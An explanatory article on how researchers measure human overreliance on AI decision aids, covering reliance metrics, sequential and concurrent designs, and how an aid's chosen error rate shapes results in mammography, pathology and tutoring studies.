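# How an aid's error rate shapes measured overreliance

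## How overreliance on a decision aid is counted

Overreliance on a decision aid means following the aid's recommendation when it is wrong. An aid is any system that recommends an answer that a person may accept or reject. Researchers first studied overreliance on automated equipment in aviation, and later on decision support in medicine. In most recent studies the aid is an AI system, or participants believe it is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust an aid and still decide that following its recommendation is the best option. Researchers can count overreliance as long as they know the right answer to every case and the aid gets some cases wrong.

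Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran an experiment of this kind with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast-imaging findings, with the help of a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They rated 10 practice images with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

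A trial is one rating of one image, and an error trial is one on which the aid's recommendation is wrong. In the main part of this experiment, the number of trials per participant, N, was 40, and the number of error trials, k, was 12. The aid's accuracy, a, is the share of trials on which its recommendation is right, here 28/40 or 0.70, and its error rate is 1 − a, or 0.30. The researchers chose that error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

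The follow rate on right advice, f_R, is the share of correct recommendations that match the participant's final answer. The follow rate on wrong advice, f_W, is the same share for wrong recommendations. When a suggestion is right, a rating is correct only if it matches the suggestion, so f_R equals the share of correct ratings in those trials, which was about 80% in all three groups of radiologists. The share of correct ratings gives only an upper limit for f_W, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion but still pick another wrong category. The inexperienced group rated correctly in 19.8% of trials with a wrong suggestion, so its f_W was at most 80.2%. For the very experienced group, the upper limit was 54.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, avoids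 this problem by counting a resident's answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

The mammography figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images alone. If those images were hard, the radiologists would have rated some of them wrong even without the suggestion.

### Concurrent and sequential designs

In a concurrent design, participants see the advice together with the case and answer once. In a sequential design, they answer, see the advice, and answer again. The sequential design comes from psychological research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The first answers also give the participants' unaided accuracy, h, the share of cases they get right with no aid.

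Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue for collecting a person's answer before showing the aid's advice. Without that first answer, a person whose answer matches the aid's may have followed the advice or reached the same conclusion independently. They also argue that a wrong answer given because of the aid's advice differs ethically from one the person would have given anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which people answer before seeing the advice, and four used a concurrent one, in which the advice appears with the task; two of these experiments used both.

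However, committing to an answer before seeing the advice is itself known to reduce overreliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists it among three "cognitive forcing" techniques that other researchers had found to reduce overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's output did. People may therefore show less overreliance in a sequential experiment than they would if the advice were on the screen from the start.

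Some researchers separate the two answers by a longer interval. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. The break makes participants less likely to repeat a remembered answer, but it also means that some changes between the two answers are ordinary variation in a person's judgement, unrelated to the aid.

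Conversations with a chatbot fit neither design well. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the user and the system go back and forth, and that there is often no single moment when the user already has an answer and then receives advice.

### The measures, computed on ten trials

In this invented example, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells in each of ten images. An estimate above 50 counts as "high" and one below 50 as "low". After each first estimate, an aid offers its own, and the pathologist answers again. The aid's estimate is on the right side of 50 in trials 1 to 7 and on the wrong side in trials 8 to 10, so a = 0.7 and k = 3.

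| Trial | Truth | First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 70 (high) | 80 (high) | 75 (high) |
| 2 | low | 30 (low) | 20 (low) | 30 (low) |
| 3 | high | 60 (high) | 60 (high) | 60 (high) |
| 4 | low | 20 (low) | 30 (low) | 25 (low) |
| 5 | high | 40 (low) | 80 (high) | 80 (high) |
| 6 | low | 60 (high) | 20 (low) | 40 (low) |
| 7 | high | 30 (low) | 70 (high) | 40 (low) |
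| 8 | low | 40 (low) | 80 (high) | 60 (high) |
| 9 | high | 70 (high) | 30 (low) | 60 (high) |
| 10 | low | 60 (high) | 70 (high) | 70 (high) |

The pathologist's first answer is right in six of the ten trials, so h = 0.6. The next table defines the common measures and gives their values for these trials. Its last column gives Raees and Papangelis's count of how many of the 22 studies used each measure.

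| Measure | How to compute it | Value here | Separates right from wrong advice? | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all trials | 7/10 | no | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the aid's ÷ all trials | 8/10 | no | 8 |
| Switch fraction | changes to the aid's answer ÷ trials where the first answer differed from it | 3/5 | no | 8 |
| f_R | final answers that match right advice ÷ trials with right advice | 6/7 | yes | 8, as underreliance (1 − f_R) |
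| f_W | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ error trials | 2/3 | yes | 13, as overreliance in any version |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | changes to a right answer ÷ trials where the first answer was wrong and the advice right | 2/3 | yes | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept ÷ trials where the first answer was right and the advice wrong | 1/2 | yes | 9 |
| Weight of advice | (final − first) ÷ (advice − first), averaged over trials | 0.5 | only if averaged separately | 1 |

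The counts for accuracy, agreement and switching understate how common these measures are, because Raees and Papangelis left out papers that reported only these measures. Their appendix lists seven studies for the switch fraction, but their text gives eight.

The agreement fraction counts every match between the pathologist and the aid, including those in trials 1 to 4 and trial 10, where the pathologist had given the same answer before seeing the aid's. The switch fraction excludes these matches because it includes only trials 5 to 9, where the two disagreed at first. It still counts the change in trial 5, which corrected a mistake, the same way as the change in trial 8, which introduced one. Either measure can be high because the pathologist used a good aid sensibly or because they blindly accepted a bad one's answers.

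The follow rates f_R and f_W separate right advice from wrong, and a concurrent experiment can supply both. However, they still count coincidental agreement as following advice. Trial 10, for example, counts towards f_W although the pathologist was wrong from the beginning and the aid's advice merely matched that answer.

Schemmer and colleagues designed RAIR and RSR to address both problems. They drop every trial on which the first answer and the advice coincide, because no one can observe reliance there, and split the rest by whether the advice was right. RAIR depends on trials 5, 6 and 7, where the pathologist accepted the correction twice and refused it once. RSR depends on trials 8 and 9, where the pathologist abandoned one right answer and kept the other. In a task with only two possible answers, 1 − RSR is the overreliance rate limited to trials on which the first answer was right.

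In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake or genuine, and the aid was wrong on eight of them. The 100 participants who saw the advice without explanations had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. That is, they changed to the aid's answer in 29.59% of the trials where this would correct a mistake and in 28.13% (100 − 71.87) of those where it would create one. They were reluctant to switch in general, and hardly more willing when the aid was right, so the RSR is weak evidence for Schemmer and colleagues' view that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. Their accuracy was 55.50% before the advice and 53.94% after it. A second group also saw which words had driven the aid's verdict. RSR alone would have shown almost no difference between the groups, since the second group's was 69.45%, but its RAIR was higher, at 38.87%. This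 group's rate of useful switching was about eight percentage points above its rate of harmful switching.

The word "overreliance" covers several of these quantities. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer, and compare how three approaches to measurement label them. On the traditional view, every acceptance of wrong advice is overreliance, including trial 10, so the pathologist's rate is f_W = 2/3. Schemmer and colleagues do not count trial 10, which makes the rate 1/2. Another formula, in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis, divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice by the number of all initial disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which gives 1/5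 for the same ten trials. This denominator includes trials with right advice, so the rate can fall simply because the aid is right more often.

The remaining school, which Casolin and colleagues call technology dominance, uses odds ratios. Its index of automation bias is the odds of abandoning a right answer to follow wrong advice, divided by the odds of keeping a right answer despite wrong advice, with both odds calculated over all trials. The pathologist did each once in ten trials, so the index is (1/9) ÷ (1/9) = 1. Values above 1 mean that the aid does net harm on such cases. Only two of the 22 studies take this approach.

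### Numerical estimates

When answers are numbers, people often move part of the way towards the advice, and a count of matches doesn't record this. The weight of advice measures the movement as a fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice, so 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. In trial 7, the pathologist went from 30 to 40 when the aid recommended 70, which gives (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system in which the mean weight was about 0.54.

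The ratio is unstable when the first answer is close to the advice, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. Trial 3 has no weight because the first answer equals the advice, which makes the denominator zero, so the average of 0.5 covers the other nine trials. If the aid had recommended 61 in trial 10, the pathologist's move from 60 to 70 would have given a weight of 10. Many researchers clip values to the range from 0 to 1, which limits extreme values but hides cases where people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

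The result also depends on which participants are included in the average. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who revised their portfolio and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included with a weight of zero.

All of these averages combine trials with good advice and trials with bad advice. To separate them, a researcher has to define wrong advice for a numerical question and then average each set of trials on its own. With the cutoff at 50, the pathologist's mean weight is 0.46 on right advice and 0.58 on wrong advice, a difference that the overall mean of 0.5 does not show.

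### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is an error in acting. In a definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a person follows a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or misses a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). Complacency is an error in checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds that the various definitions share a common core, in which a person monitors the aid less often than the situation calls for and failures follow. The measures above record only the action, so a radiologist who studied an image closely and one who barely glanced at it add the same amount to f_W if both accept the same wrong category.

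### Three routes from error rate to result

The error rate that an experimenter chooses can affect these results through arithmetic, through behaviour, and through the number of informative trials.

An aid's error rate arithmetically affects measures that pool all trials, because it changes the mix of right and wrong advice even if people respond to each kind exactly as before. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates how such a measure can mislead. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses (following right advice, overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. When an aid is usually right, people can raise the pooled score by following it more often, even if they get no better at telling right advice from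 wrong.

Participants may start checking the aid's recommendations if they often see it fail, or stop checking if they never do, so f_W itself may change with the error rate.

The number of informative trials matters because a participant can overrely only when the aid is wrong. The pathologist's RSR is calculated from two of the ten trials. At an error rate of 1%, a session of a hundred trials would contain one error trial, and if the pathologist's first answer on it were wrong, RSR would be undefined.

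## How experimenters set the aid's accuracy

Researchers can learn little about overreliance from a session in which the aid is wrong only once, so they usually decide in advance how often it will be wrong. Some keep the error rate of a real model. Others write the advice themselves, weaken a model until it makes enough mistakes, or select cases so that a fixed share of a model's predictions are wrong. These methods can produce the same accuracy with very different errors.

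### Real models, scripted advice and weakened models

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, without altering its error rate. It correctly answered 68.9% of 952 test questions, which covered subjects including science, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The researchers influenced this figure by choosing the questions. They looked for tasks on which AI clearly outperformed lay people, and they left out one set of questions because the model got 98.3% of them right.

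Scripted advice gives the experimenter more control. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) showed participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five versions of the aid. Four versions had an accuracy of 0.66, which Li and Steyvers considered high enough to be useful but not so high that participants would follow the aid uncritically. The fifth had an accuracy of 0.55, which was typical of unaided people in their pilot studies and was also the participants' mean unaided accuracy in the experiment.

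An accuracy of 0.66 suited a study of how people use an aid's confidence, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how common overreliance is. Researchers who pick an aid that people are unlikely to follow uncritically cannot find out how often people would uncritically follow a more accurate one.

Experimenters can also choose at random which recommendations are wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave 30 science questions to each lay participant and 30 diagnostic cases to each doctor. For each problem, they drew a confidence score c at random between 0.5 and 0.95, then made the recommendation right with probability c. The average of c is 0.725, the midpoint of that range, so the aid should be right on about 72.5% of problems. In the sequences they drew, it was right on 71%.

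They also built an overconfident aid for the science questions. It displayed c, but its real chance of being right came from a second draw between 0.5 and c, with values near c most likely. For a given c, this draw averages (0.5 + 2c) ÷ 3. The average over all problems is 0.65, and the aid was right on 64% of them.

When the aid's errors are drawn at random, participants can see different numbers of them. Over 30 independent draws at an accuracy of 0.725, the expected number of errors is 8.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so one participant might see six errors and another eleven. Without help, the doctors were right on 74% of cases, slightly more than their aid.

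Some experimenters insert errors into a real model's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group could consult a large language model's unmodified suggestions on six clinical vignettes. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions on three of the six, and this group reasoned less accurately. The physicians chose whether to consult the model, so some may have seen fewer than three errors. The difference between the groups therefore depends on both how often physicians looked at the suggestions and how often they followed them.

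In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) scripted the AI's suggestions in one round and weakened a real classifier in another. Participants predicted whether university students would complete their studies or drop out. The researchers wanted enough cases in which either the participant or the AI was wrong. People in a preliminary study solved a little under 70% of the cases, but even simple models solved more than 95%, which would mean less than one error in 15 tasks on average. In the first round, the researchers therefore scripted 11 right and 4 wrong suggestions, then constructed an explanation of which data supported each one. In the second round, they limited the classifier's training data and iterations so that it was also 73% accurate.

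Across both rounds, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. However, the explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the text and bar chart appeared only in the second round, while the participants without explanations were in the first. The AI's suggestions were equally accurate in both rounds, but they came from different sources and may have been wrong about different students.

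### Sampling right and wrong predictions

For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and another to identify a person's profession from an online biography. The models were right on 80.8% and 75.4% of new cases, respectively. The researchers lowered the accuracy that participants experienced to 62.5% by sampling 10 cases with right predictions and 6 with wrong ones for each participant. They decided against using a weaker model because its errors and explanations would not be realistic for an acceptable aid.

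Chen and colleagues used enrichment, which means choosing cases so that the aid errs more often in the experiment than it does in use. At the models' own error rates, 16 cases would have included three or four errors on average. They also divided the cases between two kinds of explanation, so each kind would have had two errors or fewer, rather than the three it had with enrichment.

In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the aid was wrong on half of the trials. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure, sampling 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of two diagnostic models.

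A team led from the University of Nottingham tracked the gaze of ten mammography readers as they assessed 60 cases, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool found 26 cancers and missed 14. It wrongly flagged 14 healthy cases and correctly left 6 unflagged, so it was right on 32 of the 60 cases.

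The table puts these designs side by side, with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues from the previous section.

| Study | Trials | Error trials | Accuracy | How the researchers set it | Reason or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 40, after 10 practice images | 12 | 0.70 | scripted | to measure automation bias at three levels of experience |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | 6 | 0.625 | sampled from a model's predictions | enough errors to explore overreliance, without a worse model's unrealistic errors |
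| Spillner and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 0.73 | scripted, then a weakened model | enough cases in which the person or the AI was wrong |
| Li and Steyvers | 100 | about 34, or 45 for one aid | 0.66, or 0.55 | scripted | useful but not followed uncritically; 0.55 to match unaided people |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 30 | about 9, or 11 for the overconfident aid | 0.71, or 0.64 | random draws | follows from the range of confidence scores |
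| von Felten and colleagues | 60 per model | 30 | 0.50 | sampled from two models' predictions | the same visible accuracy for both models |
| Eye-tracking study in AuntMinnie | 60 | 28 | 0.53 | enriched set of real cases | to study the effect of incorrect suggestions |
| Vignette trial in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 6 | 3 | 0.50 at most | errors inserted into a model's output | to see whether AI-trained physicians resist wrong advice |
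| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence items | 122 items, shared among participants | 76 | 0.38 | a model's own rate on selected items | items on which human input was most likely to help |

None of these aids was right more than 73% of the time, although some of the models behind them were considerably better.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues tested 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced radiologists. They began with 10 practice images with correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the next 40 images, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 19.8% in the inexperienced group and to 45.5% in the very experienced group.

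The experiment did not test readers without the aid. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The drop of 60 percentage points in the inexperienced group therefore compares wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy on the 28 images that had them, which would make the drop larger than it would be against unaided readings.

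*Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, also criticises the error rate as far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and gives this as one reason not to apply the figures directly to practice.

Whether a 30% error rate is unrealistic depends on the kind of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of AI on 447,676 screening examinations. The proportion of misses was between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the threshold at which the AI flagged a mammogram. The proportion of false alarms ranged from 10.77% at a high threshold to 71.83% at a low one. An AI system with a low threshold can therefore be wrong on far more than 30% of mammograms, nearly always by flagging healthy women. The comparison is loose because Dratsch and colleagues counted a wrong BI-RADS category as an error, while the review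 counts a wrong decision to flag or clear a mammogram.

The error rate matters for f_W only if it changed how the radiologists treated the suggestions. Frequent errors may have made them more suspicious than they would be of a clinical system, in which case they would follow wrong advice even more often in practice. The inexperienced radiologists do not seem to have become very suspicious. Diagnostic Imaging reports that their median rating was nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the radiologists' decisions had no clinical consequences. This may have led them to follow wrong advice more often than they would in practice, since radiologists may check less carefully when no patient depends on the result.

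### Accuracy in a subset of the cases

Researchers can also change the aid's accuracy by selecting which cases to study. Xu and colleagues wanted human help where the model was least sure, so they selected the tenth of each question set with the lowest model confidence, or the fifth in one set. They showed participants the model's two most likely answers only on these questions. The model was right on 46 of the 122 such questions in the analysis (37.7%), compared with 68.9% of the full test set. Its accuracy on the full test set therefore overstates its accuracy on the questions where participants saw its answers.

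Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Of the answers counted in that 61%, 22% were correct, presumably because participants had picked the model's second candidate. The share of answers that followed wrong advice to a wrong answer, f_W, was therefore about 0.61 × 0.78 = 0.48 rather than 0.61.

The selection also made the task harder for people. Without help, individual participants answered 43.5% of the full test set correctly, but only 28.4% of the low-confidence questions. If a researcher compared reliance on the low-confidence questions and on the rest, both the aid's accuracy and the participants' own would differ.

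### Different errors at the same accuracy

Two aids with the same accuracy can differ in how many misses and false alarms they make. Suppose 20 of 40 mammograms show cancer. One aid misses 12 of the cancers but raises no false alarms. Another finds every cancer but flags 12 healthy women. Both have an accuracy of 28/40 = 0.70. A radiologist who always follows the first aid sends 12 women with cancer home, while one who always follows the second calls 12 healthy women back for further tests.

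In the eye-tracking study, the AI's two kinds of error had opposite effects on readers' accuracy. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% without the AI and 39% with it. If we treat these medians as averages and pool the 28 error trials, the gain offsets part of the loss, and readers' accuracy falls by only 7 points, from 46% to 39%.

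The gain is surprising because wrong advice should make people perform worse. It may be because the tool marked any region that it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so some false alarms came with low scores that may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie shows a healthy mammogram on which the tool marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region on this mammogram without the AI, compared with two when they used the AI. Counting the tool's output in such a case simply as "wrong" leaves out what the readers learned from it.

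The direction of an error also mattered in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

von Felten and colleagues deliberately held accuracy constant while the errors varied. Their 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease. They trained the other on data in which about nine cases in ten were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. On the same test cases, the balanced model was right 81.9% of the time and the unbalanced one 73.2%, but participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each.

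With the balanced model, participants' mean RAIR was 0.55 and their mean RSR was 0.58. With the unbalanced model, RAIR was 0.12 and RSR was 0.75. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so many of the unbalanced model's suggestions probably looked implausible to them. They resisted its wrong advice more often, but accepted only 12% of its corrections. A researcher who measured only RSR would conclude that a biased model reduces overreliance. The models' correct predictions also differed in their mix of diseases, so the comparison reflects all of their suggestions, not just their errors.

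Errors can also be easier or harder to recognise. The four versions of Li and Steyvers' aid with an accuracy of 0.66 differed in how well their displayed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' final accuracy was 0.67, about the same as the aid's, when the confidence was uninformative, and 0.78 when it separated the answers almost perfectly. Participants also reached 0.78 with the aid whose accuracy was only 0.55, because its confidence was just as informative and they could see which answers to reject.

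### Arguments for and against enrichment

The main argument for enrichment is that errors may otherwise be too rare to study. At a miss rate of 0.12%, the highest in the systematic review, a reader would have to assess more than 11,000 mammograms to see 14 misses. The eye-tracking study included that many in 60 cases. More error trials also give a more precise estimate of f_W. Another advantage of enrichment over scripting errors or weakening a model is that a real system made the errors.

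The main argument against using unusual cases is that people may behave differently when they assess them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides evidence from 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists had already assessed all of them in routine screening, where cancer is rare, and radiologists in the study assessed them again with and without AI.

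| Setting | Cancers detected, of 379 | Healthy cases cleared, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Enriched study without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Enriched study with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |

The researchers calibrated the AI to perform like radiologists in routine screening. Without AI, the radiologists in the study flagged far more of the same mammograms than routine screening had, both with and without cancer. Using the AI moved their results part of the way back toward those of routine screening. With it, they missed 39 cancers that they had detected without it and detected 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23, but they still detected 52 more cancers than routine screening had. The loss alone therefore doesn't show that the AI would make screening worse, because its size depends heavily on how readily the radiologists flagged mammograms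 in the study without AI.

Radiologists in a study also know that no patient depends on their decision, so the high share of cancers may not explain the whole shift from routine screening. The researchers enriched the set with cancers, not with AI errors, but a study of a rare disease can't include many missed cancers without including many cancers. In the eye-tracking study, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer.

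Enrichment can also make the task harder, because cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, unaided participants correctly answered 43.5% of those the model got right and 19.3% of those it got wrong. Adding more of the model's errors to such an experiment would lower h and produce more wrong answers that match the aid's by coincidence. Researchers can detect this problem by having people answer the same cases without the aid, as Chen and colleagues and the Nottingham team did. But these unaided answers don't show how the same people would treat an aid they had rarely seen fail.

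## How accuracy enters agreement and switch rates

Agreement and switch rates combine responses to right and wrong advice, so both depend on the proportion of each that an aid gives, even if people's behaviour never changes. People may also adjust to an aid's accuracy, but the effect of the proportion is easier to see if their behaviour stays fixed.

### Agreement with the aid

Right advice makes up a share a of all trials, and participants follow a share f_R of it. Wrong advice makes up the remaining 1 − a, and participants follow a share f_W of that. So:

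agreement fraction = a·f_R + (1 − a)·f_W

The agreement rate is a weighted average of the two follow rates, and the aid's accuracy sets the weights. A participant who follows 90% of right advice (f_R = 0.9) and 50% of wrong advice (f_W = 0.5) agrees with an aid of accuracy 0.60 on 74% of trials and with an aid of accuracy 0.99 on 89.6%. The participant follows half of all wrong advice in both cases, so the higher agreement rate does not indicate greater overreliance.

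Part of this agreement would exist even if the participant never looked at the advice. In a task with two possible answers, someone who ignores the aid still matches it whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the person is as likely to be right when the aid is wrong as when it is right, then:

agreement when ignoring the aid = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

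The table compares the two participants, with an unaided accuracy of h = 0.8 for both.

| Aid accuracy | Agreement, f_R = 0.9 and f_W = 0.5 | Agreement when ignoring the aid | Difference | Wrong advice followed, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.102 | 0.005 |

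As the aid becomes more accurate, total agreement rises but the part caused by the aid falls. Compared with someone who ignores the aid, the first participant agrees with right advice 10 percentage points more often (0.9 against 0.8) and with wrong advice 30 points more often (0.5 against 0.2). A more accurate aid gives wrong advice on fewer trials, so the larger increase applies less often.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree. If each picks at random among the wrong answers in a task with m options, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − a)(1 − h)/(m − 1). With four options, the person who ignores an aid of accuracy 0.60 agrees with it on 51% of trials instead of 56%. At an accuracy of 0.95, the difference is less than one percentage point because the person and the aid are rarely both wrong.

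### An overreliance rate with no AI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four conditions that showed GPT-4's labels, either alone or with explanations. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 0.8, so four of the 20 labels in each AI condition were wrong. They defined overreliance as making an incorrect decision by following an incorrect suggestion.

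Their results include an overreliance rate of 51.6% for the tutors and 53.6% for the online participants in the condition without AI, where nobody saw a suggestion to rely on. The rate is the share of wrong judgements on responses that the AI had labelled wrongly. Because the task has only two answers, every wrong judgement on such a response matches the AI's label, even if the participant never saw it. When participants saw the labels, the rates were 66.0% and 75.5%, so most of what the measure counts as overreliance also occurred without AI.

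Chen and colleagues used the condition without AI as a baseline and found significantly higher overreliance in the conditions with AI. Many experiments lack this baseline, so their f_W includes an unknown amount of coincidental agreement.

### Correcting for unaided agreement

Simply subtracting the baseline would make people who already agree with the aid look less influenced by it, because they have less room to move. A better correction divides the change by the share of answers that could have changed:

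adoption rate = (match rate with the aid − match rate without it) ÷ (1 − match rate without it)

A researcher has to calculate this separately for right and wrong advice. The table gives both results for the tutoring experiment, in the condition where participants saw the AI's label with no explanation.

| Group | Advice | Match without AI | Match with AI | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 18% |
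| Tutors | wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 30% |
| Online participants | right | 77.7% | 86.6% | 40% |
| Online participants | wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 47% |

Both groups followed right labels more often than wrong ones, but they also matched right labels more often when they couldn't see them, so the uncorrected difference doesn't show that they could tell right labels from wrong ones. After the correction, neither group adopted right labels more readily than wrong ones. Wrong labels seem to have had more influence, but with four error trials per person in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3% among tutors and from 71.4% to 74.2% among online participants, because four labels in five were right.

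The adoption rate is a net figure, so people who move away from the advice offset those who move towards it.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made this correction case by case when they reanalysed ten datasets from areas such as medical diagnosis and fake-video detection. Five recorded each person's answers with and without AI advice. For the other five, they compared people who saw the advice on a case with a control group that judged the same case alone, then averaged the adoption rates over cases.

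They counted a case as zero adoption if everyone in the control group agreed with the AI, or if the calculated rate was negative or above 1. The first rule lowers the average because it counts cases that contain no information about adoption as zeros. Replacing negative values with zero raises it. In one dataset, only five people had judged each hotel review without help, so a single person's answer could move the baseline for a review by 20 percentage points. Calculating the rates over whole groups, as in the table above, avoids much of this noise but hides differences between cases.

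The baseline must also come from a comparable group. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) combined several people's answers to each question by taking the most common one. One set of factual questions initially had about seven answers per question from people without AI assistance, but only about three from people with it. The unaided group's combined answers were more accurate simply because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of the assistance. The researchers removed the extra answers before the final analysis.

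### Switching after a disagreement

The switch fraction avoids the problem of coincidental agreement, but the aid's accuracy still affects who is right when the two disagree. In a two-option task with independent errors, the aid is right and the person wrong on a share a(1 − h) of all trials, and the reverse is true on a share (1 − a)h. The aid is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

s = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

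If a person's accuracy (h) is 0.7, the share of disagreements in which the aid is right (s) is 39% when the aid's accuracy is 0.6 and 79% when it is 0.9. If the aid and the person are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements.

The switch fraction is an average of two rates. People switch to right advice at a rate of RAIR and to wrong advice, in a two-option task, at a rate of 1 − RSR:

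switch fraction = s·RAIR + (1 − s)(1 − RSR)

Suppose the person with h = 0.7 accepts 60% of the aid's corrections and 30% of the wrong advice that contradicts a right answer. The switch fraction is then 42% with the less accurate aid and 54% with the more accurate one.

If the person switches in half of all disagreements regardless of who is right, the switch fraction is 50% with both aids, even though 61% of the switches introduce an error with the first aid and 21% do with the second.

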